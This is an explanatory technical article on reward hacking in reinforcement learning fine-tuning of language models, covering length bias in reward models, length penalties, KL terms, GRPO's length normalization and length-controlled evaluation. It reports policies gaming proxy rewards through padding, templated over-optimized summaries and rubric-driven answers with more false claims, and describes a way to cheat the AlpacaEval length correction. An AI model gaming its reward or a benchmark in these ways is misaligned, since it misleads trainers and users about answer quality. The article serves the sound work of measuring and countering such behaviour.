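# Length bonuses and other countermeasures against reward hacking in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

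## The training loop and the terms that can be added to its reward

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning comes late in the training of a language model, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and, usually, to follow instructions by imitating written examples. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring rule grades them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first use at scale to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and describes the method as central to current training pipelines.

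Trainers want good answers but can only compute a score. A model can often raise its score by writing more text, repeating itself, or settling on a formula that happens to score well, without necessarily improving its answers. Trainers therefore add terms to the reward, such as length bonuses or penalties, or change the scoring rule. The effect of an added term depends on where it enters the training loop.

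### One training step

The model being trained is usually called the policy. It is a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The policy writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A response ends when the policy produces a special end token or reaches a length limit set by the trainer. Training can therefore change the length of responses. If it makes the end token slightly less probable at every position, responses get longer.

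In each training step, the policy samples one or more responses, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. A reward function then assigns a number to each finished rollout, but typically not to the tokens along the way. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, an estimate of what the policy usually scores on that prompt, to get the advantage. The update makes the rollout's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated policy.

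*DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's report on a model for mathematics, describes a training run on about 144,000 questions. The policy generated 64 rollouts per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long, and the trainers updated it once after each round of sampling.

### Learned and verifiable rewards

Quality enters this loop only through the reward number, so it matters a great deal where the number comes from. One source is a reward model: a language model with a small extra component that returns a single score for a prompt and a response. Its training data are comparisons in which a person, or another AI model, saw two responses to the same prompt and picked one. Trainers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model of preference, which turns a difference in scores into a probability that the first response wins:

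$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means minimizing $-\log\sigma\bigl(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\bigr)$, averaged over the data, where $y_c$ is the response the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter. The zero point is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every score changes none of the probabilities.

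Length does not appear in the formula, but the reward model can still learn to favor it. If raters picked the longer response somewhat more often than not, for whatever reason, a score that rises with length will fit their choices better than one that ignores it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found a bias toward longer summaries in OpenAI's reward models for summaries of Reddit posts. They asked labelers to improve summaries with minimal edits. When the edits also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

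A verifiable reward replaces the fitted score with a check. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches a known answer or if a program passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. A correct answer gets the same reward whatever its length. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, note that a reward for the final answer does not depend on the steps that led to it, so a correct guess with an invented derivation can get the same reward as a real proof.

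Findings about learned rewards do not automatically apply to verifiable rewards, or vice versa. When outputs get longer under a learned reward, the reward model is an obvious possible cause. Under a verifiable reward, the cause must be something else, perhaps the algorithm or the fact that longer reasoning reaches more correct answers.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms dominate current practice. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who developed it on simulated robots and Atari games. It maximizes

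$$J_{\text{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}_t\Bigl(\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage at token $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. The clip function keeps this ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.10 when it was sampled, then once updates have raised that to 0.12, raising it further doesn't increase the objective until new rollouts are sampled. Clipping limits each round of updates, but the policy can still change a lot over hundreds of rounds.

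PPO gets its baseline from a second network, the value function $V$, which learns alongside the policy to predict the reward still to come. In the simplest case, with one reward $R$ at the end of the response and no discounting, the advantage at a token is $R$ minus $V$'s prediction at that point.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the value function, which is typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced it. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_G$ with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$ and uses the group as its own baseline:

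$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_i\frac{\sum_t\bigl(C_{i,t}-\beta D_{\text{KL}}\bigr)}{|y_i|},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here $C_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term (the minimum in the formula for $J_{\text{PPO}}$) for token $t$ of rollout $i$, with $A_i$ as the advantage. $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in a rollout, and dividing by it gives each token in a long rollout less credit or blame. The $D_{\text{KL}}$ term penalizes drift from the reference model. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so training reinforces the filler in a successful answer as much as the substance.

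DeepSeek's run used a learned reward, but the formula works equally well with a verifiable one. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a verifier gives each rollout 0 or 1. If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the verifier's reward.

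### The terms added to the score

Most of the countermeasures that act on the reward are special cases of one expression:

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)+\ell(|y|)+\alpha\,H(\pi_\theta)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term, $r$, is the learned score or the result of the check. A trainer can leave out any of the other terms by setting it to zero.

The length term $\ell$ depends only on the number of tokens. A length bonus rises with that number, the simplest being $c\,|y|$ with a positive $c$, and a length penalty falls with it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tried two shapes. One is a penalty, which they added to a learned score:

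$$\ell(|y|)=\Bigl(1-\frac{|y|}{N}\Bigr)\,s$$

Here $N$ is a length the outputs should not exceed, and $s$ is a running average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch, which keeps the term on the same scale as the score. Each extra token lowers the reward by $s/N$. The other form is $1-\bigl|\,|y|/L-1\,\bigr|$, which peaks at a target length $L$, so it rewards added length below the target and penalizes it above. It replaced the learned score in an experiment.

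Entropy measures how spread out the policy's probabilities are. For the next token it is

$$H=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ that could come next. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69; a split of 99% to 1% gives 0.06. With a positive $\alpha$ the term is an entropy bonus, and it keeps the policy trying different outputs. Strictly, entropy is a property of the policy and not of any one response. Schulman and colleagues accordingly put the bonus in the objective that PPO maximizes, next to the clipped term, and not in the reward.

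The last term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares the policy with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. Its logarithm is positive when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and the average of that logarithm over the policy's responses is the KL divergence between the two. Singhal and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.04 in their standard runs. At that setting, a response loses 0.4 points of reward if it is about 22,000 times ($e^{10}$) as probable under the policy as under the reference model.

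Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for including this term: it deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the policy near text of the sort the reward model saw in training. Both are visible if one splits the divergence in two:

$$-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi_\theta)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy over whole responses. A KL penalty is thus an entropy bonus plus a reward for text that the reference model is likely to generate.

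PPO implementations usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward, token by token, so it affects the advantage. GRPO keeps it out of the advantage and subtracts it in the objective. With verifiable rewards, many trainers now leave it out. Lambert reports that many adaptations for reasoning models turn it off entirely, and *AgentMath* (2025), on solving mathematics problems with tools, omits it to help exploration. This makes some sense because, without a reward model, there is no need to stay close to the text a reward model was trained on. But removing the penalty also removes the entropy bonus it contains, which the trainer may have to restore by other means.

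### Reward hacking and over-optimization

Reward hacking is raising the reward in ways that do not improve, or that damage, the quality the reward is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues say it occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs that maximize the proxy objective used in training while degrading the true objective. A particular pattern that does this, such as padding or flattery, is called an exploit.

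Over-optimization is training a policy past the point where a rising learned reward still goes with rising quality. The reward model is trained on comparisons that cover a limited range of text. Early in training, the policy writes text within that range, and score and quality rise together. With enough optimization, the policy moves to text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the reward model's scores are unreliable.

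Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths and had people compare the results with summaries written by humans. As the policies were optimized further against the reward model, quality rose at first, then fell, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. They printed eight samples from a heavily over-optimized policy. One post concerned a landlord who had left a broken fridge unrepaired for a month, and its summary begins: "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It goes on to misspelled remarks about harm to the lease, an obscenity and a plea for help. The other seven follow nearly the same template, whether the post is about learning gymnastics or losing a job, though the gist of each post is still barely recognizable.

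Most exploits are less obvious, and a small bias in the score is enough to produce one. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg, and the learned score equals true quality plus 0.005 per token. The last two columns add the length penalty defined above, with $s=1$.

| Response | Tokens | True quality | Learned score | With penalty, N = 200 | With penalty, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good short answer | 60 | 2.0 | 2.30 | 3.00 | 2.70 |
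| The same answer, padded | 260 | 1.5 | 2.80 | 2.50 | 1.20 |
| A bare number of minutes | 5 | 1.8 | 1.83 | 2.80 | 2.78 |

The padded answer gets the highest learned score. If these three responses formed a GRPO group, the advantages would be +1.24 for the padded answer, −1.21 for the bare number, and −0.02 for the good short answer, so the update would barely reinforce or discourage the best response. Setting $N$ to 200 subtracts 0.005 per token, which exactly cancels the learned score's bias toward length and restores the right order. Setting it to 100 doubles the penalty, and the bare number then scores highest. In a real run, the size of the length bias is unknown.

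The same reward model can thus produce outputs that are too long or too short, depending on the settings. Singhal and colleagues saw the average answer in a question-answering task grow from 100 to 230 tokens under PPO with a learned reward. But their penalty formula gives its highest value, $s$, to an empty response, so the policy gains by cutting text whenever the cut lowers the reward model's score by less than it raises the length term. A verifiable reward does little to prevent this. Every correct answer scores 1, so any length penalty, however slight, favours the shortest correct answer, even if it leaves out an explanation the reader needed.

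A length bonus of $c\,|y|$ encourages repetition because a repeated sentence adds as much reward as a new one of the same length and is easier for the policy to write. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty limits this, because repetitive text would probably diverge more from what the reference model writes.

Outputs can also become alike even when the reward is not faulty. Expected reward is an average over the policy's responses, so it is highest when the policy always gives the top-scoring one. Without an entropy or KL term, the reward does not penalize a policy for giving nearly the same response to a prompt every time, a condition known as entropy collapse. The Reddit summaries instead shared a template across different posts. A policy can do that while still varying its wording on each post, so measuring entropy one prompt at a time can miss it.

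## Measuring how much a learned reward pays for length

In the egg example, the learned score rose by 0.005 for every token. In a real reward model, the increase per token results from the comparisons the model learned from. Nobody chooses it, so a trainer who wants to cancel it has to estimate it first.

### How a taste for length gets into the reward model

Preference data usually have a slight bias toward the longer response. A trainer can measure this bias by calculating the percentage of pairs in which the longer response is preferred; 50% means no bias. Singhal and colleagues did this for three public datasets, then trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each.

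| Dataset | Text | What decides the winner | Longer response wins | Reward model accuracy | Score–length correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Long answers to open-ended questions | Human raters | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Answers on technical Stack Exchange forums | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Dialogue | The prompt behind each response | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

RLCD used no raters. A language model wrote both responses in each pair, the losing one after an instruction such as to be unhelpful, yet the tilt toward longer responses is still the largest of the three. Human taste is therefore only one way for length to influence the labels. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found a similar tilt in dialogues that Anthropic had collected from human raters, where the preferred response was the longer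 one in 58% of test pairs.

These margins are small. If a reward model's only input were which of two responses is longer, it would minimize the Bradley–Terry loss by scoring the longer one $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ points higher, where $p$ is the share of pairs in which the longer response is preferred. That difference is 0.23 points on WebGPT and 0.54 on RLCD.

The length bias becomes large because the reward models learn so little else. Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero. Where it was large, the higher-scoring response was usually the longer one, and nearly always so when the model had wrongly scored the rejected response higher. Length is easy to learn, so it dominates the score if the other differences between responses are hard to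 learn. On RLCD, most of the correlation between length and reward remained even after they balanced the data by length.

A learned reward can also favor short answers. The same researchers trained a reward model on comparisons of harmlessness, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, presumably because a short refusal is often harmless.

### Testing a reward model before training

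The most direct test is to sample several responses to each prompt from the policy about to be trained, score them, and correlate score with length. The correlations in the table are calculated across eight responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts. A correlation of 0.72 means length accounts for about half the variance in scores among responses to the same prompt.

The correlation between score and length should be measured within prompts. Some questions call for long answers, and a reward model may score all the answers to those questions highly. This raises the correlation pooled over all prompts but does not push the policy toward length, because the training algorithm subtracts a baseline for each prompt. The pooled correlation can therefore be near zero even when the within-prompt correlation, which does affect the policy, is not. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth,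 Fein and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a published correction that estimates the trend of score against length over pooled responses and subtracts it. On prompts from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the correction cut the average magnitude of the pooled correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, the four newer models ended up with negative correlations, three of them larger in magnitude than before the correction.

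A second test needs only labeled pairs. The trainer splits them by whether the preferred response was longer or shorter and computes the reward model's accuracy on each group. Zhao and colleagues found that a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B picked the preferred response in 80.7% of pairs when it was longer and 56.9% when it was shorter. For a model based on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the latter below chance. The models' overall accuracies, 70% and 66%, don't show this gap. Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve to score against length. It rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, in some cases dipping slightly, so neither a single correlation nor a constant per-token penalty can capture the relationship.

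Both tests have the weakness that longer responses may differ from shorter ones in other ways. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using grade-school mathematics problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem has a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model with no length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

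None of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested passed. The oldest, built on a small model called DeBERTa, was near chance on answers of ordinary length but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, and Fein and colleagues think these efforts can overcorrect.

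Current reward models thus look much less biased toward length than those of 2023, though the studies used different responses, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Across the same five models, the average size of the within-prompt correlation was about 0.10 on AlpacaEval prompts and 0.08 on the mathematics problems. Pooled correlations are still higher. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then led that benchmark. The Skywork model also penalizes padding in mathematics, so a positive pooled correlation does not establish that a model rewards padding.

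*PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training dataset, scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The overall correlation between length and score was 0.31, and the longest answer scored highest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The paper concludes that length is not the dominant factor. That seems right, but reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference for length over hundreds of updates.

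### How much of the reward gain comes from length

All of these tests use existing responses. To find out how the bias affects a policy, a trainer has to run some reinforcement learning, if only a short pilot, and compare the policy's outputs before and after.

Singhal and colleagues sorted both sets of outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide. If the policy has learned to write better answers, by the reward model's lights, scores should rise within each bucket. If it has only learned to write longer ones, scores within buckets should stay put while outputs move into the higher-scoring buckets. They averaged the gains within buckets, weighting each bucket $b$ by the number of outputs in it:

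$$\text{non-length gain}=\sum_b \frac{n_b^{\text{before}}+n_b^{\text{after}}}{N}\,\bigl(\bar r_b^{\,\text{after}}-\bar r_b^{\,\text{before}}\bigr)$$

Here $n_b$ counts outputs, $N$ is the total from both sets, and $\bar r_b$ is a bucket's mean score. Dividing the result by the overall rise in mean score gives the share of the improvement that length does not explain. An invented example with 100 outputs before training and 100 after:

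| Tokens | Outputs before | Mean score before | Outputs after | Mean score after | Gain in bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100 | 60 | 0.00 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 101–120 | 30 | 0.50 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 121–140 | 10 | 1.00 | 60 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| All | 100 | 0.25 | 100 | 0.83 | |

The mean score rises by 0.58. The buckets hold 70, 60 and 70 of the 200 outputs, so the non-length gain is (70 × 0.20 + 60 × 0.10 + 70 × 0.05) / 200, or about 0.12. That is 20% of the improvement, and the other 80% comes from the move to longer outputs. The non-length share would be 27% if the buckets were weighted using only the outputs from before training, and 14% using only those from after.

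In the real runs, which used PPO with a learned reward, nearly all of the measured improvement on WebGPT came from writing more. The non-length share of the improvement was 2% on WebGPT (0.02 of a rise of 0.82), 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because average length more than doubled and few buckets held outputs from both before and after training, which are needed to measure a gain. The researchers repeated the runs with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept WebGPT outputs much closer to their original length. The share of the gain not explained by length rose to 15% on WebGPT, though the total gain was much smaller. It was 19% on RLCD and 57% on Stack, so length still accounted for most of the gain on two of the three datasets. Stack may be the exception partly because its answers were near the length limit from the start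 and had little room to grow.

The calculation divides up the learned score and does not measure quality. A longer answer that scores higher might really be better.

### Training on length alone

If length explains most of the gain, a reward based only on length should do nearly as well. Singhal and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned score with a formula that peaks at a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They also sampled eight answers to each prompt from the policy before reinforcement learning and kept the longest. A panel of prompted OpenAI models compared the outputs of both methods with that policy's ordinary outputs, on 500 prompts per dataset.

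| Method | WebGPT: tokens | Win rate | Stack: tokens | Win rate | RLCD: tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 100 | 50% | 203 | 50% | 59 | 50% |
| PPO, learned reward | 230 | 58% | 257 | 58% | 94 | 63% |
| PPO, length-only reward | 118 | 56% | 252 | 59% | 98 | 64% |
| The same without a KL penalty | 167 | 53% | 248 | 58% | 163 | 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 | 48% | 249 | 57% | 117 | 52% |

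The length-only reward came within two points of the learned reward on every dataset. By this measure, whatever the reward models had learned about the content of answers added almost nothing beyond what rewarding length alone achieved.

These results don't show that people would have preferred the longer answers, because the panel consisted of language models, which may themselves be biased toward length. If so, the same bias would have inflated the results for both rewards. But length alone did not determine the panel's judgments. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight samples was longer than the length-trained policy's output but did much worse. Removing the KL penalty made outputs even longer on those two datasets and erased most of the gain on RLCD, where the win rate fell from 64% to 51%. Training toward a target length while staying close to the original model evidently changed something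 besides the token count. The researchers guess that it taught the policy to write more descriptive answers. The experiment included no human ratings, so it does not show whether those answers were more useful.

### Comparing outputs at equal length

Studies of newer model judges disagree about how much they favor length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges compared summaries of 200 articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, although the winner was on average only 13 or 14 words longer. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports nearly the opposite, with a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it examined on MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks. The 74% figure includes pairs in which the longer summary deserved to win. The 0.011 figure depends on one grading prompt and one fixed definition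 of a difference in length, and the paper warns against generalizing from it.

A safer approach is a length-matched comparison, which compares two models' outputs at equal length. The simplest version reuses the buckets above but replaces the learned score with ratings from a judge or a person. It has the same limits as those buckets, because it fails when the two models' output lengths hardly overlap.

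When output lengths do not overlap, one can plot quality against length for several training runs and find the frontier, the runs that no other run beats on quality with the same number of tokens or fewer. In the WebGPT columns above, the frontier consists of the original policy (100 tokens, 50%), the length-only policy (118 tokens, 56%) and the policy with the learned reward (230 tokens, 58%). The learned-reward policy scored two points higher than the length-only policy but used 112 more tokens, and two points is about the sampling error of a win rate over 500 prompts. This method takes a lot of compute because it needs several runs with different output lengths.

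The third way is statistical, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced its best-known form. The original AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. It was easy to game by prompting for more detail. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 50% against itself by definition, 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when prompted to be concise.

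The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts for each model:

$$P(\text{model wins on } x)=\sigma\Bigl(\theta+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta_x}{\operatorname{std}(\Delta)}+\psi\,\gamma_x\Bigr)$$

$\theta$ is the model's general quality, $\Delta_x$ is how much longer its answer to instruction $x$ is than the baseline's, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline. Because the tanh function flattens out, extra length matters less as the difference grows. Setting $\Delta_x$ to zero after fitting and averaging the predicted probabilities estimates how often the model would have won with answers as long as the baseline's. For example, if $\theta=-0.4$ and $\phi=0.8$, and we ignore difficulty, the predicted chance of winning is 55% when the model's answer is one standard deviation longer and 40% when the length term is zero.

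With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three prompts. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. This improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Chatbot Arena's voters probably have biases of their own.

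A cheater can fool the regression by cutting every answer to a few characters, except those that clearly beat the baseline and are about as long. Nearly all the losses are then short answers, so the regression attributes them to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. With doctored GPT-4 outputs, this raised the score from an uncorrected 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced it to 12.2%, more than three times the uncorrected score. A simpler correction, averaging the win rates on longer and shorter answers, was far more vulnerable: the same method raised its score by about 41 points.

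A more ordinary problem arises after reinforcement learning if a policy's answers are longer than the baseline's by a similar amount on nearly every instruction. The length term is then almost constant, so its effect cannot be separated from $\theta$ using the data alone. The estimate depends on the penalty on $\phi$, which is designed to attribute the judge's preferences to the model's quality before length. The correction also does not remove the judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists, unless someone adds a term for them.

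Benchmarks that grade answers one at a time need a different adjustment. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lowers the scores of answers longer than the median length of ten models' answers (1,151 characters for its standardized cases) and raises the scores of shorter ones. An answer with a safety-critical error scores zero regardless of length. This kind of adjustment rewards brevity itself, whereas the AlpacaEval regression only estimates what the result would be if the answers were equally long.

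### Whether longer answers are more informative

All of these corrections could remove part of the reward that reflects real human preferences. People often want detail, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that the true correlation between length and human preference is exactly zero. If longer answers contain more of what the reader needs, some of the increase in reward with length is justified.

Researchers can measure how much a learned reward favors length by varying length and content separately. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five model judges this way, using answers padded with filler and answers cut short. All five could recognize the more complete answer when the other had been truncated. Three of them nonetheless preferred the padded version to the original, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude leaned slightly against padding, at −0.12.

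Graders that work from a rubric, an explicit list of what a good answer must contain, may be less prone to this. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade all the answers. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 depending on the grader. But one model family averaged about 230 characters per answer and a mark of 0.875, while the other averaged about 520 characters and a mark of 0.868. Lin concludes that on any one question the answer that covers more of the rubric is both longer and better, and that wordiness itself does not raise the mark. The study has only two families and no human markers, so it cannot rule out that the wordier family wrote slightly worse answers and that a small bias toward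 length made up the difference.

Meeting more of a rubric's items does not always mean a better answer once a policy trains on that rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used GRPO with a reward based on a language model's judgment of whether each rubric item was met, rather than on a fitted score or an exact check. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on items that require something to be present in the answer. Over training, answers to medical questions grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For the same prompt at different points in training, length had a correlation of 0.525 with the share of presence items met, and essentially none with items that require an error to be absent.

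The longer answers contained more information but also more false statements, at about the same rate per claim. Three judges working without the rubric rated the final policy's answers about one point higher than the original model's on completeness, on a seven-point scale, but lower on factual correctness and about one point lower overall. The lower overall rating is partly due to the judges being instructed to score a long list with several errors below a short accurate answer. Many patients would agree with that instruction, but it is a value judgment that the trainer has to make and can't settle by measuring length.

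Length can also be a symptom of another fault in the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes policies whose rubric scores rose while their answers became less appropriate to the question. A length-matched variant's answers were 42% shorter but no more appropriate. A policy trained on a redesigned rubric won 83% of decided blind comparisons in medicine and 79% in science when both policies had the same 2,048-token budget.

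## How the training algorithm itself lengthens or shortens outputs

Training can make outputs longer or shorter even when the reward does not depend on length. The reward is one number for a whole response, and the algorithm has to spread it over the response's tokens. Common ways of doing this treat short and long responses differently even when they earn the same reward. If outputs grow during training, debiasing the reward model may therefore not address the cause, and with a verifiable reward there is no reward model to debias.

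### GRPO's division by response length

Because GRPO divides by response length, it weights each token of a response with advantage $A$ and length $|y|$ by $A/|y|$. In a failed response with an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 if the response is 100 tokens long, but only −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long. The update also reinforces short correct responses more strongly per token than long ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and argued that it leads the policy to prefer short correct answers and long wrong ones.

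Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that a longer response also has more tokens to sum over, so the numerator grows along with the denominator. They are right about the value of the loss, which is $-A$ at any length. But the policy changes according to the gradient, and there the division matters. For rollouts sampled from the current policy, before any clipping,

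$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Bigl(\frac{A(y)}{|y|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Bigr)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Bigl(\frac{A(y)}{|y|}\Bigr)$$

where the right-hand side treats each response's advantage as a fixed number. The update is the same as if the trainer had used $A/|y|$ as the reward. If every response had an advantage of −1, the policy could improve its average by writing longer ones, because −0.001 is better than −0.01. Without the division the average would be −1 whatever the policy wrote, and nothing would push length in either direction.

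The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so the pressure to shorten successes and the pressure to lengthen failures partly cancel. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) gives this as the reason the effect on GRPO is not very significant. It reports a more pronounced effect in GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response and clips whole responses. According to the same paper, outputs get longer when accuracy is low and shorter when it is high.

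Two experiments fit the idea that incorrect responses drive the growth in length. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), training on both correct and incorrect responses gave longer outputs than training on correct responses alone. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), incorrect responses were longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO. The second result is weaker evidence, because answers to hard questions tend to be both longer and more often wrong.

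Liu and colleagues found that every popular open-source PPO implementation they examined divides the loss by response length, as GRPO does, even though PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

### Two ways to remove the division, and their costs

Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), sums over tokens without dividing by response length. Dividing by a constant, such as the maximum response length, also works, since it only rescales the step size. In their runs, wrong answers stopped getting progressively longer and reasoning performance held up. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the group's standard deviation, so comparing it with GRPO does not isolate the effect of removing length normalization. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024),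 a survey, lists seven other methods that omit length normalization.

Replacing standard GRPO with its unbiased variant seems to affect length more than accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training on successes alone with training on failures alone, and the performance trends were the same with both algorithms.

A constant normalizer reduces bias but increases gradient variance, according to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026). With equal advantages, a 10,000-token rollout has 100 times the total weight of a 100-token one, so a few long rollouts can dominate an update.

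The other common fix comes from DAPO, an open-source training system built on GRPO. It divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token equal weight. Long wrong responses no longer get a smaller penalty per token, but they now count for more in total. Take a group of eight with two correct responses of 500 tokens and six wrong ones of 1,500. The advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, as in the earlier example. Multiplied by length and summed, the advantages come to about +1,730 for the correct responses and −5,200 for the wrong ones. Under GRPO's own averaging, the two totals would be equal in size. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) describes this as a systematic negative bias. Dividing by a constant has the same problem.

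Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, propose a compromise. They average over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong responses, then weight each average by its number of responses:

$$J_{\text{BA}}=\frac{k}{G}\,L_{+}+\frac{G-k}{G}\,L_{-}$$

Here $k$ is the number of correct responses in a group of $G$, and $L_+$ and $L_-$ are the clipped objective averaged over the tokens of the correct and incorrect responses, respectively. In the example above, this restores equal weight to the correct and incorrect responses. Within each set, long responses still count in proportion to their length.

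They compared the three rules by training on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards for 500 steps, using groups of 16. The table gives accuracy at the last step, averaged over six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Training set | Model | Average per response first | Average over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k | Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
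| Polaris | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
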